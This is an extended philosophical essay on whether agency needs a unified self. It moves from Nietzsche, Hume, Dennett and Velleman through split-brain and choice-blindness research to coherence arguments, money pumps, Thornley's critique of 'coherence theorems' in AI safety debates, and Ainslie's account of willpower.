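Some of these positions fit together badly. It would be odd for drives to manipulate deliberation if deliberation had no effects. Katsafanas rejects the third position, partly because Nietzsche describes priests changing people's behavior by reinterpreting their suffering. Stern replies that Nietzsche did publish the third position, and that one passage introduces it with the words "more strictly speaking", which makes it hard to dismiss as exaggeration. If Nietzsche held the fourth position, agreement between a person's reflection and her drives would be only agreement among drives.

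Stern's evidence is strong, and Mollison, who concedes that Nietzsche's thoughts about how drives form a hierarchy are hazy, offers his own reading only as a possibility worth considering. Stern does not object to anyone building their own theory from Nietzsche's ideas, so long as they admit where it departs from him. So Riccardi's account of rank and Katsafanas's account of unity are worth assessing on whether action needs a unified will, even if Nietzsche held neither consistently.

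### Self-mastery without a master

Stern reports Sebastian Gardner's earlier attempt to make sense of the contradictions. Gardner holds that Nietzsche has a theoretical project, which explains the self away, and a practical one, which urges people to master themselves, and that the two don't form a coherent philosophy. The practical project seems to need the self that the theory denies. In section 560 of *Daybreak*, for example, Nietzsche says that we can tend our drives as a gardener tends his plants. Stern remarks that, if we take Nietzsche's other statements seriously, this gardener would be the "blind tool" of the lilies and would himself consist of carnations.

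Section 109 of *Daybreak* suggests a reply. When Goethe disciplined himself, one of his drives was disciplining the others. Admiring Goethe may strengthen a similar drive in a reader, because conscious thoughts can alter motives. So an ideal of self-mastery can change people even if they have no self apart from their drives to adopt it.

This explains how an ideal can have effects, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether to follow it. As Korsgaard said, nobody makes up her mind by waiting to see which of her motives will win. The reader has to consider reasons for and against. If Nietzsche means that such thinking has no effect, Gardner is right that he can't also recommend self-mastery. But if he means only that people always think with the drives they have, the recommendation makes sense. The mother in Murdoch's example had no position outside her own motives when she looked again at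 her daughter-in-law, and she still changed her mind.

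## The single self as a useful fiction

Nietzsche thought grammar misleads us into believing in a chooser behind our choices. About 150 years earlier, David Hume had looked for such a being in himself. Whenever he looked, he found some particular perception, such as heat, cold, love or hatred, and never anything that had the perceptions. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739, Book 1, Part 4, Section 6), he concludes that people are "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions". He compares the mind to a theatre where perceptions come and go, and says that it has no simplicity at any one time and no identity over time.

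Hume still had to explain why we take the bundle to be one thing. According to UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, he says that memory makes our perceptions resemble one another, and that perceptions also cause one another, as when one thought drives out a second and brings in a third. He therefore compares the soul to a republic whose members are bound by ties of government and always give way to new ones, and a person's character to the republic's laws. Korsgaard's comparison of a person to a state relied on a shared way of making decisions, whereas only causes and effects hold Hume's republic together.

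Hume wasn't satisfied with this. In the appendix he added in 1740, which *Selections on Personal Identity* reprints, he says that the subject has led him into a "labyrinth", and that he can neither correct his earlier opinions nor make them consistent.

### A centre of gravity called Gilbert

Daniel Dennett agrees that nobody will ever find a self by looking inward, but he doesn't think we should stop talking about selves. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992), he compares a self to the centre of gravity of an object such as a lamp. A centre of gravity has a position but no mass or colour, and it isn't one of the object's parts. If you stick chewing gum to the handle of a jug, the jug's centre of gravity jumps to a new place without passing through the points between. Even if a machine's centre of gravity always coincided with one iron atom in its crankshaft, it would be a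 mistake to identify the two. Yet centres of gravity are useful in explanations. A low centre of gravity can explain why a lamp stays upright, just as being nailed to the table can.

Dennett calls a centre of gravity a theorist's fiction, meaning an abstraction we use to describe and predict how things behave. He thinks a self is the same kind of fiction. A person talks constantly about what they have done and why, and we make sense of this talk by supposing that it has one main character. Dennett thinks it would be a mistake to look for that character in the brain, just as it would be a mistake to look for an object's centre of gravity among its atoms.

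Dennett uses a thought experiment to argue that a fictional character doesn't need an author with a self, as Ishmael seems to have had in Melville. He imagines a machine that writes novels. It isn't conscious, and its designers didn't plan any particular novel. One day it prints "Call me Gilbert", followed by Gilbert's life story. Readers can learn a great deal about Gilbert, even though there is no Gilbert inside the machine.

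Dennett then imagines that the machine has wheels and a television eye, and that its story follows what happens to it. If you hit it with a baseball bat, Gilbert soon gets hit in the story by someone who looks like you. If you lock it in a closet, it calls for help, and when you let it out, it sends you a thank-you note signed "Gilbert". It is now very natural to treat Gilbert as somebody, though Dennett insists that the computer still doesn't know what it is doing, and adds that your brain doesn't either.

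Fictional characters can also be indeterminate. Conan Doyle never says whether Sherlock Holmes has a mole on his left shoulder blade, so there is no fact about whether he does. Dennett thinks something similar is true of selves, except that a living person can keep adding to the story. On this view, there may be no answer yet to whether the parent at the office door cares more about her friends or her children, and how she lives over the next few years may supply one. Dennett also thinks that in some rare psychiatric cases, the best account of what one body does involves two or more selves, and that this is no more mysterious than introducing a second centre of gravity.

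Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, keeps the comparison but bases the self on a person's psychology in general rather than on a story. One advantage is that this account could apply to animals. The second creature, which finishes each trip before it switches, has no story about itself, but we can predict what it will do by treating it as one animal that sometimes seeks water and sometimes warmth.

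### What the fiction is for

If there is no inner author, something else has to explain how people do complicated things. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky describes a child building a tower of blocks. One process starts and stops the building. It sets off others that find a block, pick it up and put it in place, and these set off simpler ones that move the arm and close the hand. None of them knows what a tower is. Minsky thinks a mind consists of a great many such processes. He calls them agents, but none is an agent in the sense of a being that does things. Dennett and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey make a similar point about termites, in a passage that Velleman quotes. A colony builds mounds and sends out raiding parties, although each termite just goes about its own business, with no plan for the whole.

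We could in principle describe the parent in this way, but the description wouldn't help her colleagues, who want to know whether to save her a seat on Thursday. They can predict this well by treating her as one person who likes their company and usually does what she says, without knowing anything about the processes in her brain. Treating her as one person also lets them hold her to a promise. If a promise committed only the motive that was strongest when she made it, nobody could rely on it the next day. Minsky thought the idea of a self was similarly useful in a person's own life because it keeps us from changing too quickly. If we changed our aims too freely, we couldn't depend on ourselves to finish long projects.

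The idea of a single self helps with prediction, promises and long projects. But the comparison with a centre of gravity fits only prediction. A chair stays upright without any concept of its centre of gravity, whereas a parent who makes a promise on Monday has to think of it as her own to keep it on Thursday.

### What split-brain patients explain

Dennett supports the claim that a person's unity is partly an illusion with the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's work on split-brain patients. These are people with severe epilepsy whose surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Each half receives what the person sees on the opposite side and controls the opposite hand, and the left half usually controls speech. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis et al., 2020) describes the classic results. When an experimenter shows a patient something on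 the left, so only the right half of the brain receives it, the patient says he saw nothing, but he can pick out the correct object with his left hand. A patient called Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but had no idea why he had drawn it.

Other patients did offer an explanation. In a test that Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described in *The Integrated Mind* (1978), a patient saw a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. When he picked matching pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The snow had almost certainly led him to choose the shovel, but the half of his brain that controls speech had no information about it. Gazzaniga attributes such explanations to an "interpreter"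 in the left half, which makes sense of whatever the person does.

More recently, in *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients. As in earlier studies, the patients couldn't compare something on the left with something on the right. But they could tell when something appeared anywhere in their field of vision, and they did much better than chance at saying where it was, how it was oriented and what it was. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words, even when they were highly confident. Pinto and his colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but doesn't create two conscious perceivers.

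Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that the two halves of the brain might be cueing each other. In one experiment that de Haan and colleagues describe, Joe saw a digit on his left and guessed aloud until he got it right, while his left hand pointed up or down to correct him. Dennett reports that a patient who feels a pencil inside a closed bag with his left hand may press the point into his palm. Pain signals reach both halves of the brain, so he can then say that the object is sharp and start guessing. Tiny movements of the eyes or face might also pass information between the halves without an experimenter noticing. If so, a patient could answer correctly in words without any single perceiver having seen the object.

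The dispute is still open. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, again argue that conscious processes remain unified. The 2020 review, whose writers include people from both sides, concludes that the evidence can't settle whether a split-brain patient has one point of view or two. Few such patients exist, surgeons cut more in some than in others, and the patients have had years to learn to compensate.

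Patients can act whichever answer is right. They behave normally in company and say that they feel unchanged, though *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* mentions that occasionally a patient's hand reaches for clothes he doesn't want to wear. Their reports are weak evidence, since they depend on the half of the brain that controls speech. Their behaviour is better evidence, and it shows that a person can get dressed, hold a conversation and go home without combining everything he perceives.

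### Giving reasons for a choice you didn't make

Few people have had this operation, so evidence about everyone else matters more. In 2005, the Swedish researchers Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published the first experiment on what they called choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the method. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three trials he used a card trick to hand them the other one. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some justified their choice with features that only the face they had rejected had. Later experiments found the same effect with consumer products and moral decisions,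 according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*.

But people who don't mention a swap may still have noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer experiments with 64 participants, swapping 8 of each person's 30 choices. They measured the participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and afterwards asked them to pick out the swapped pairs.

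In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the experimenters swapped some of the chosen pictures for ones the participants hadn't chosen. Participants pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time and later identified 83% of those they had let pass. Their pupils widened after swaps whether or not they said anything. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap, nine thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen.

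The second experiment used faces, as Johansson and Hall had done. People identified only 29% of the swaps they had not pointed out, which fits the original claim better. However, they also identified only about half of the swaps they had pointed out aloud, so failing to remember a swap isn't good evidence that someone missed it at the time.

Grassi and colleagues call their evidence conclusive, which seems too strong. People who remember a swap afterwards may partly be working out what must have happened, and someone holding a printed photograph has more reason to trust it than someone looking at a screen. But their results make it unlikely that, in general, most unreported swaps go unnoticed. They also cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of the swaps. People seem easiest to fool when they have chosen between similar things they don't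 care much about.

### From false explanations to no self

We can now set out the argument that such evidence is supposed to support:

1. People sometimes sincerely explain what they did by reasons that had nothing to do with it.
2. So when people explain their actions, they are interpreting their own behaviour, much as an observer would.
3. We believe in a single self behind our actions because of these explanations.
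4. So our belief in that self is no evidence that it exists.
5. So there is no unified self.

The shovel case supports the opening premise, and so does the face study if at least some participants were really fooled. The step to the second claim is weaker. People sometimes misremember things, but it doesn't follow that remembering is always inventing. The split-brain patient also had a special reason for getting it wrong, since the operation had cut him off from the relevant information. According to Dennett, Gazzaniga thinks the most likely hypothesis to investigate is that the operation reveals a talent everyone has. Dennett goes further and says we all seem to be "virtuoso novelists", but the results of Grassi and colleagues give some reason to doubt that people invent so much of what they say about their choices.

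The third claim leaves out another source of the belief in a single self. Korsgaard thinks we have to regard ourselves as one agent when we decide what to do, before there is any action to explain. A person could be very bad at explaining her past actions and still need this assumption to decide what to do.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the fourth claim either, because discrediting a witness doesn't show that nothing happened. Dennett also needs the idea that simple processes can do everything an inner supervisor would do, so that we have no reason to believe in one. This is a good argument against an inner supervisor, but not against the other kinds of unity a person might have. The parent's choices can fit together without a supervisor, just as the second creature reaches water and warmth without one. A false explanation also doesn't make an action any less hers. If she says she stayed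 at the bar because it was a colleague's last day, when she was really dreading the train, staying was still her action.

### Who is telling the story, and to whom?

If the self is a character in a story, the story seems to need a teller and a listener. Dennett answers that the brain produces the story without being anybody, just as the machine produces Gilbert's. To explain the listener, he adapts a speculation by the psychologist Julian Jaynes. Our ancestors got into the habit of asking for help aloud, and one day one of them asked a question when nobody else was there. He heard it himself and the answer came to him, because speaking had connected two parts of his brain that had no good direct connection. Dennett thinks silent thought developed from talking to oneself in this way. This is hard to test, but it shows how a story could have an audience within one head without a self already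 being there.

In "The Self as Narrator", Velleman grants that an unconscious machine might write a novel, but he argues that Dennett's robot needs to do more. A robot clever enough to thank you for letting it out of the closet should be clever enough to tell you before it goes in, so that you don't lock the door. It must then actually go in, or you will look for it in the wrong place. So the robot has to keep its story true to what it does, and also act as it said it would.

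In Dennett's own examples of multiple personality, patients reportedly change their walk, handwriting and pursuits along with the story they tell. If separate processes controlled speech and movement independently, we might expect a patient to walk like one character while telling another's story. Velleman concludes that speech and movement must be influencing each other.

Velleman illustrates how this could amount to making a decision. Suppose one of the robot's routines is pushing it towards the supply closet for new batteries and another is pushing it about equally hard towards the library to fetch a book. The robot is also disposed to do what it says it is doing, so if it says "I'm heading for the library", this added motive is enough to send it there. Either announcement would have come true, so the robot has something to decide. It chooses whichever action makes more sense as the next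 step in its story, given its circumstances and motives, which Velleman thinks are its reasons.

People also announce what they will do in order to get themselves to do it. Someone pottering about the office says "I'm going home" to get himself out of the door. Velleman concludes that the self is both invented and real. The main character in a person's story about himself is someone who acts on his own descriptions of himself, and the person telling the story does exactly that, so "we really are the characters whom we invent". But an announcement can only decide what someone does when his competing motives are already fairly evenly balanced. If a parent says that she is leaving when her wish to stay is far stronger, her statement is false.

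Velleman cites experiments in support. People who predict that they will vote are more likely than average to do so, though keen voters are also more likely to predict it. Studies of emotion are better evidence because the experimenters changed how people described themselves. Participants who felt aroused acted annoyed or euphoric depending on which feeling the experimenters led them to think they had. Shy people acted less shyly in unfamiliar company when they attributed their anxiety to something else.

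A person's description of himself can also become true because he accepts it, without putting him in charge of what he does. Velleman discusses an example from the psychologist Prescott Lecky, who in 1945 described an intelligent student who can't learn to spell despite years of extra lessons. Lecky thinks the student has accepted that he is a bad speller and misspells words to remain consistent with this. Velleman thinks Lecky exaggerates but hopes he is partly right, since the same motive might help to explain why an honest person doesn't steal. But the student seems to have little control over his story about himself. To improve, he needs to ask whether the story is a good one, not only whether his next mistake fits it. So Velleman's account of the self as a narrator explains how a person's view of herself can control what she does, but agential authority seems to need some standard beyond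 a coherent story.

The unity Velleman defends also holds only at a single time. Most of the stories people tell about themselves cover something as short as eating a meal or answering the phone, and nobody joins them all into one. He therefore denies that a life story makes someone the same person from childhood to old age. In *Making sense of ourselves* (2016), Lynne Rudder Baker argues against Dennett that stories alone can't explain personal identity, and Velleman can agree with her.

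### A fiction or an assumption?

Dennett (2016), in *Artifactual selves*, replies to Baker that the self is an abstraction, like the Equator, dollars, poems and software, and that calling it a fiction doesn't make it an illusion. A dollar, for example, isn't identical with any piece of paper, but you can buy lunch with one because people treat dollars as money and rely on each other to keep doing so. If selves are like this, the parent's self is real enough to make promises.

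A fiction of this sort helps us predict what people will do, while Korsgaard's assumption that we are unified is one we make when deciding what to do ourselves. Suppose the parent's colleagues have noticed that she comes for the drink on seven Thursdays out of ten. This helps them decide whether to save her a seat, and they could replace their idea of her as a single person if they had a better method of prediction. But even if she knows the figure and believes that she is a society of simple processes, she still has to decide what to do this Thursday. When she decides to go home, she assumes that the woman who gets on the train will carry out what the woman at the door has decided.

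An assumption we can't avoid can still be false, as this one can be for a person who keeps changing her mind. If the parent gets off at the next station, goes back to the bar and then sets out for home again, she was wrong to think that her decision had settled anything. But whether the assumption is true depends partly on her. If she usually does what she has decided to do, she is someone whose decisions settle what she does, and her colleagues can rely on her too.

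## How much coherence any pursuit of goals needs

The parent's colleagues predict what she will do by treating her as one person with wishes and plans. People predict what dogs, spiders and chess programs will do in much the same way, although none of these has to think of itself as a single agent. So we can also ask how well a being's aims must fit together for it to pursue goals at all, whether or not it governs itself.

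### Goals as patterns in behaviour

Davidson argues that to interpret people we have to assume they are mostly consistent, and Dennett extends this point to anything that seems to pursue goals. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. We can work from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. We can assume that it will work as its makers designed it to, as we do with an alarm clock. Or we can take the intentional stance, where we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. We start by assuming it is perfectly rational and assume less as its behaviour requires.

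Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires consists in being something whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Suppose a man asks for water, pours it away, asks again, and refuses the glass. We might guess that he is testing the tap or playing a joke. But if everything he does next contradicts each new guess, no set of desires predicts his behaviour better than chance, and on Dennett's view he has no particular desires. In milder cases, such as self-deception, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly what someone believes.

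Dennett's strategy of predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires seems to work too easily. We can predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it already is. Dennett replies that this tells us nothing we didn't already know. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter rule, the "unity condition", under which we may credit an animal with a goal only if the goal unifies behaviour that otherwise has nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it meets a certain chemical, the chemical alone explains the waving. If an animal digs, climbs, waits and chases, and these behaviours have in common only that they tend to bring it food, we have a reason to say that it wants food.

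Bennett's condition requires a range of behaviour to fit one goal, but it doesn't require an animal's goals to fit one another. He imagines an animal whose desires never conflict, but only as a simplification. The first creature is a harder case because its needs always conflict. Wherever we put it on the strip, it walks to the middle and shuttles between 4 and 5. If we heat the whole strip, it walks to 0 and drinks, and if we put water everywhere, it walks to 9. These results fit an animal that seeks both water and warmth, although an observer who saw it only on the normal strip might conclude that it likes the middle. Bennett says that what counts is how an animal would behave in possible surroundings as well as actual ones, so we can credit the first creature with two goals although it normally reaches neither. The interpretive argument therefore doesn't exclude a being whose goals defeat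 each other where it lives, though it does exclude one whose behaviour makes no sense in any surroundings.

### Shea's separate requirement

Some philosophers think that a goal is a real state inside a system, not just a pattern in its behavior. On this realist view, a system could have any combination of goals, so nothing guarantees that they fit together. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that realists should add coherence as a separate requirement. He is discussing what would make an AI system an agent, but his main example is human. Someone at a buffet wants to eat a lot and also wants his friends to think well of him. If he piles up his plate, scrapes half of it back when a friend looks over, and then piles it up again, he will neither eat a lot nor impress his friends.

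Shea thinks systems can be agents to different degrees, depending partly on how coherent they are and partly on how sophisticated they are at representing goals and working out how to reach them. He thinks more sophisticated systems need more coherence, because a system with more elaborate ways of choosing is more likely to undermine with one action what it was trying to achieve with another. He doesn't require perfect coherence, since a good deal of incoherence is normal in people.

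Other accounts with several dimensions differ on whether to include coherence. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* lists goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons, but not coherence. *Agency from a causal perspective* includes coherence and suggests measuring it by how similar a system's goal is from one decision to the next. By that measure, the third creature, which always seeks the lowest total discomfort, is more coherent than the second, whose goal changes at each end of the strip. Yet the second gets both water and warmth, so a high score on this measure does not guarantee that a creature does well.

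The coherence requirement is better put as the claim, which Shea makes elsewhere, that an agent shouldn't act in a self-undermining way. Weighing goals consistently is one way to avoid this, and persistence is another. Shea thinks that an agent achieves behavioural coherence by weighing its goals against one another fairly consistently. But the first creature does this perfectly, since it always acts on the larger need, and it still gets into trouble because each step changes the needs it is comparing. The second creature doesn't weigh its needs at all while it is walking, and its walks succeed.

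Shea also says, surely rightly, that a system which undermines itself is less able to achieve any of its goals. But this doesn't yet show that the system is less of an agent rather than just a less successful one, since the man at the buffet still acts each time he picks up the spoon.

### The money pump

Decision theorists have a more exact argument against one kind of incoherence, cyclic preferences. Suppose a woman prefers a concert to a play, the play to a film, and the film to the concert, and will pay £1 to swap any ticket for one she prefers. She starts with a concert ticket and £10.

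1. She pays £1 to swap the concert for the film.
2. She pays £1 to swap the film for the play.
3. She pays £1 to swap the play for the concert.

She now has the ticket she started with and £7. After two more rounds she has £1. An agent that someone can exploit like this is called a money pump.

Rohin Shah, who writes about AI safety, proves a general version in the discussion under *There are no coherence theorems*, a post by Elliott Thornley. Suppose an agent has a price for every change from one state of the world to another, and nobody can profit by taking it through a series of changes that ends where it began. If the agent would pay to go from state 1 to state 2, and pay again to go from 2 to 3, it must demand money to go from 3 back to 1. Otherwise, whoever traded with it would profit from the round trip. To break even, the woman with the tickets would have to demand at least £2 for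 the last swap.

This shows that her three preferences together can lose her money, although any two of them would be harmless. But she only loses money if somebody offers her the swaps and she takes each one without thinking about the next. If she saw what was coming, she could refuse to trade and keep her concert ticket. A hermit could have circular preferences all his life and lose nothing. As *Agency and Coherence* points out, such traps arise only by accident in a world without other agents, whereas coherent agents will look for incoherent ones to exploit.

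The money pump also doesn't show that the woman isn't an agent. She makes each swap deliberately, to get a ticket she prefers. The argument depends on her being an agent, because nobody can sell anything to a being without preferences.

The argument also depends on what counts as ending up back at the start. Suppose that each step on the strip uses one unit of a creature's food. The second creature uses 18 units to walk from the water to the warmth and back. Judged only by its position, it has gained nothing, but it has been warm in between. The first creature uses 2 units to go from 4 to 5 and back, and those steps are wasted because it has neither drunk nor got warm.

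### Preferences with gaps

Someone can avoid circular preferences and still not rank every pair of options. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you found them equally good, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose the egg. But the dollar may make no difference, because you neither prefer one nor find them equally good. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and preferences with such gaps are incomplete.

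A committee that moves only when no member objects has such gaps. If one member prefers the concert and another the play, the committee keeps whichever ticket it has, and a small discount on the other won't change that. Nobody can pump money out of it. Each swap must leave every member at least as content as before, so a series of swaps can't end with the original ticket and £3 less, which every member likes less than what they began with. (A committee that decides by majority vote has no such protection.)

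But this safety can keep a creature from meeting its needs. If thirst and cold could each block any step on the strip that made them worse, a creature that started at 4 would never move, because every step worsens one or the other. No one could exploit it, but it would never drink or get warm.

A person with gaps in her preferences doesn't have to keep what she has. When she has no preference between two options, she may pick either, and that seems to expose her to a different money pump, which Thornley takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose she can have the egg and a dollar, or give up both for a choice between the album and the egg alone. She doesn't prefer the egg and a dollar to the album, so she might go on to that choice. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so she might then pick the egg and lose a dollar she could have kept.

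Her preferences allow this loss but don't force it on her. Thornley suggests preventing it with a policy of never choosing something she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg with a dollar, she must then take the album. He also argues that the policy never makes her act against a preference, provided she knows what offers are coming and her strict preferences are transitive (if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z). Suppose the policy ruled out the album as worse than what she had turned down, leaving only something she liked even less. Then everything on offer would be worse than what she had turned down, and she would have foreseen this and not turned it down.

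This policy requires her to remember what she has refused. Two people with the same preferences and the same two options may have to choose differently because they have refused different things in the past. So an agent that can't rank its options can protect itself by keeping track of its choices. Bratman thought that Sartre's young man, who can't compare staying with his mother and leaving to fight, needs something like this too, though Thornley's policy requires much less of him. He can change his mind as often as he likes, as long as he doesn't end up with something worse than he has already refused.

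### Do any theorems require coherence?

Some writers on AI safety have drawn a much larger conclusion from such arguments. They say that "coherence theorems" show that any agent will be liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They reason that sufficiently advanced artificial agents won't choose such strategies, so these agents will act as if they were maximising some quantity.

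Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid guaranteed losses. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions, but it isn't about losses. One of these conditions is completeness, which rules out gaps in the agent's preferences. "Dutch book" arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they apply to an agent's degrees of belief and not to its preferences. The complete class theorem shows that policies which avoid guaranteed losses maximise expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete. In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four conditions, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness.

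Thornley's critics reply that he has defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One critic of *There are no coherence theorems* prefers the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's looser definition, in which a coherence theorem shows that an agent that avoids some kind of self-inflicted loss must be consistent in some corresponding way. Shah's result about round trips qualifies under this definition. Shah adds that a plain-English summary can't list every assumption of a theorem. Thornley answers that Shah's result only rules out circular preferences, which is much less than showing that an agent maximises expected utility.

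Shah concedes that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, and thinks the two of them agree about the facts. Their remaining dispute is mostly about whether earlier writers made a serious mistake or just left out an assumption. Another critic says that Thornley needs a stronger case against completeness. But Thornley claims only that money pumps don't force advanced agents to have complete preferences, and one workable policy is enough to show that, at least for agents that can look ahead and remember. The criticism would be fair if he claimed that advanced agents will have gaps in their preferences.

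Shah also thinks these theorems can't show that a system has goals in the first place, which matters for the strong claim that all agency requires unity. The theorems assume that an agent has preferences and describe how those preferences should fit together, so he thinks anyone who believes a system has goals must argue for that separately.

### Acting without reflection

Nothing so far has required a being to think about its goals, but Davidson gives a reason why it might have to. *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* (Suppes, 1985) summarises his argument that animals without language have no beliefs. He argues that the idea of belief comes from interpreting language, and that a creature with beliefs must have the concept of belief and therefore understand that beliefs can be true or false. If this is right, and pursuing a goal takes beliefs, then only creatures that can reflect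 on their beliefs can pursue goals.

Suppes finds this unpersuasive. A monkey that picks up a stick to reach a banana outside its cage seems to believe that the stick will reach. Crawling children learn what they can safely do long before they can talk, and it is hard to credit a child who speaks in single words with a concept of truth. Even if, as Davidson could say, we are only speaking loosely when we ascribe beliefs to monkeys and babies, the monkey's behaviour still needs an explanation. Hurley offers one in *Making Sense of Animals*, arguing that an animal can act for reasons that it has no concepts for. The animal's end explains why it may try another means when one fails, which a fixed response to a stimulus could not explain.

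Steward (2022) suggests in *Animal Agency* that agency may not need beliefs or intentions. A bird building its first nest may have no idea what the nest is for. People also do things without intending to, such as absent-mindedly scratching an itch. And we don't need to know whether Frankfurt's spider has beliefs to see that it acts when it walks, but not when a child moves its legs with strings.

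Steward does set a limit, however. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, swims by beating tiny hairs on its surface. Steward thinks that if the temperature and acidity of the water and a few other factors fully determine its movements, there is nothing left for the paramecium to settle, and we needn't call it an agent. A cow wandering across a field seems different, because it could have gone another way or set off a little later. Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, looks for coordinated behaviour by the whole organism, as opposed to a process in one of its parts, so even the paramecium's swimming can count as agency.

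At least the first three creatures are probably not agents by Steward's test, since a rule fixes every step they take. All four would be agents by Burge's test if they were real animals. But neither test separates the first creature from the second. Steward's test concerns freedom and Burge's concerns whether the whole animal is moving, so a creature could pass both and still make no progress because its steps undo one another. Neither test requires an agent to reflect on its motives.

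### Which creatures fail

The first creature is the only one of the four that fails to reach anything it seeks, because it turns round too easily. Suppose it turns round only when the other need exceeds the one it is relieving by at least a set margin. If it starts at the water with a margin of 1, it behaves exactly as before. Larger margins have the following effects.

| Margin | Where it ends up | Drinks again? | Gets warm? |
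|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between 4 and 5 | No | No |
| 3 | Between 3 and 6 | No | No |
| 5 | Between 2 and 7 | No | No |
| 7 | Between 1 and 8 | No | No |
| 9 | Between 0 and 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 11 | Stays at 9 | No | Yes |

With a margin of 9, it becomes the second creature. A smaller margin makes it more persistent but no better off, because walking halfway to the water does not relieve its thirst. With a larger margin, it never leaves the warmth, even when its thirst is as bad as it can get.

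Animals seem to have mechanisms for sticking to a course of action. A dung beetle with a ball of dung has to get it away from the pile before other beetles steal it, without accidentally circling back. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) quotes researchers who found that a beetle keeps to its course over stones, through bushes and even across an experimenter's hand. To do this, the beetle only has to keep going and needn't compare escaping with its other aims.

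The third creature may also fail, but in a different way. Its preferences are complete and never run in a circle, so it would pass the theorems' tests, and it achieves its aim of minimizing total discomfort. But it never gets warm. If that is bad for it, the fault lies in how much weight it gives to warmth, which no demand for coherence will correct. The second and fourth creatures don't fail, at least when nothing gets in their way.

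How persistent a creature has to be also depends on where it lives. If the water were at 4 and the warmth at 5, the first creature's original rule would work well, because it could drink, take one step, get warm, and step back.

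## Agents made of parts that bargain or vote

The second creature gets both water and warmth, although neither need rules the other and no higher part decides when each gets its turn. Plato thought that a soul, like a city, needs one part to rule. Several writers have proposed instead that parts with different aims can form one agent by following a procedure, such as bargaining, voting or bidding.

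### A bargain with later selves

In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), the American psychiatrist George Ainslie applies this idea to willpower. He suggests that a person is more like a population of bargaining agents than a chain of command. He starts with how people value delayed rewards. On his account, a reward's value falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. In the simplest version, its present value is its amount divided by (1 + the delay in days).

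Suppose a woman can have 55 now or 100 tomorrow.

| What she is comparing | Smaller, earlier reward | Larger, later reward |
|---|---|---|
| Today's choice | 55 | 50 |
| The same choice, seen ten days ahead | 5 | 8.3 |
| Today's choice plus the same choice 10 and 20 days later | 62.6 | 62.9 |

Ten days ahead she prefers to wait for the 100, and she changes her mind only about five hours before the 55 is due, although she has learned nothing new. If she discounted at a fixed rate, say by half for each day of delay, she would prefer the 55 at any distance and would have nothing to struggle with. A review of the book, also called *Breakdown of Will*, describes the same reversal in someone like the writer John Cheever, who plans in the morning to work in the evening but prefers drink for part of the afternoon.

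The last row of the table shows how she might get through such a period. If she treats today's choice and the next two as a single choice, waiting is worth more than giving in, even now. If she included only one later choice, giving in would still be worth more, by 60 to 58.3. Monterosso and Ainslie, in *The behavioral economics of will in recovery from addiction*, call grouping choices in this way choice bundling.

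But today she can make only today's choice, so she needs some reason to count the later ones. Ainslie argues that she predicts them from what she does now. If she gives in today, she will expect to give in again, and if she waits, she will expect to wait again. If she expects to give in later whatever she does today, giving in is worth 62.6 and waiting only 57.6. If she expects to wait later whatever she does today, giving in is worth 67.9 and waiting 62.9. So she waits only if she thinks today's choice will settle the others. Being sure that she will wait later can lead her to give in as easily as being sure that she won't.

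Ainslie therefore describes willpower as a bargain among successive selves. Each would like to take the 55 while the others wait, but each has a reason to wait, because its lapse would lead the woman to expect more lapses. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, he calls these agreements "self-enforcing" and says that they don't require a separate faculty of will. He accepts that this makes people harder to predict, because the same rewards can lead the woman to wait or give in, depending on what she expects of herself.

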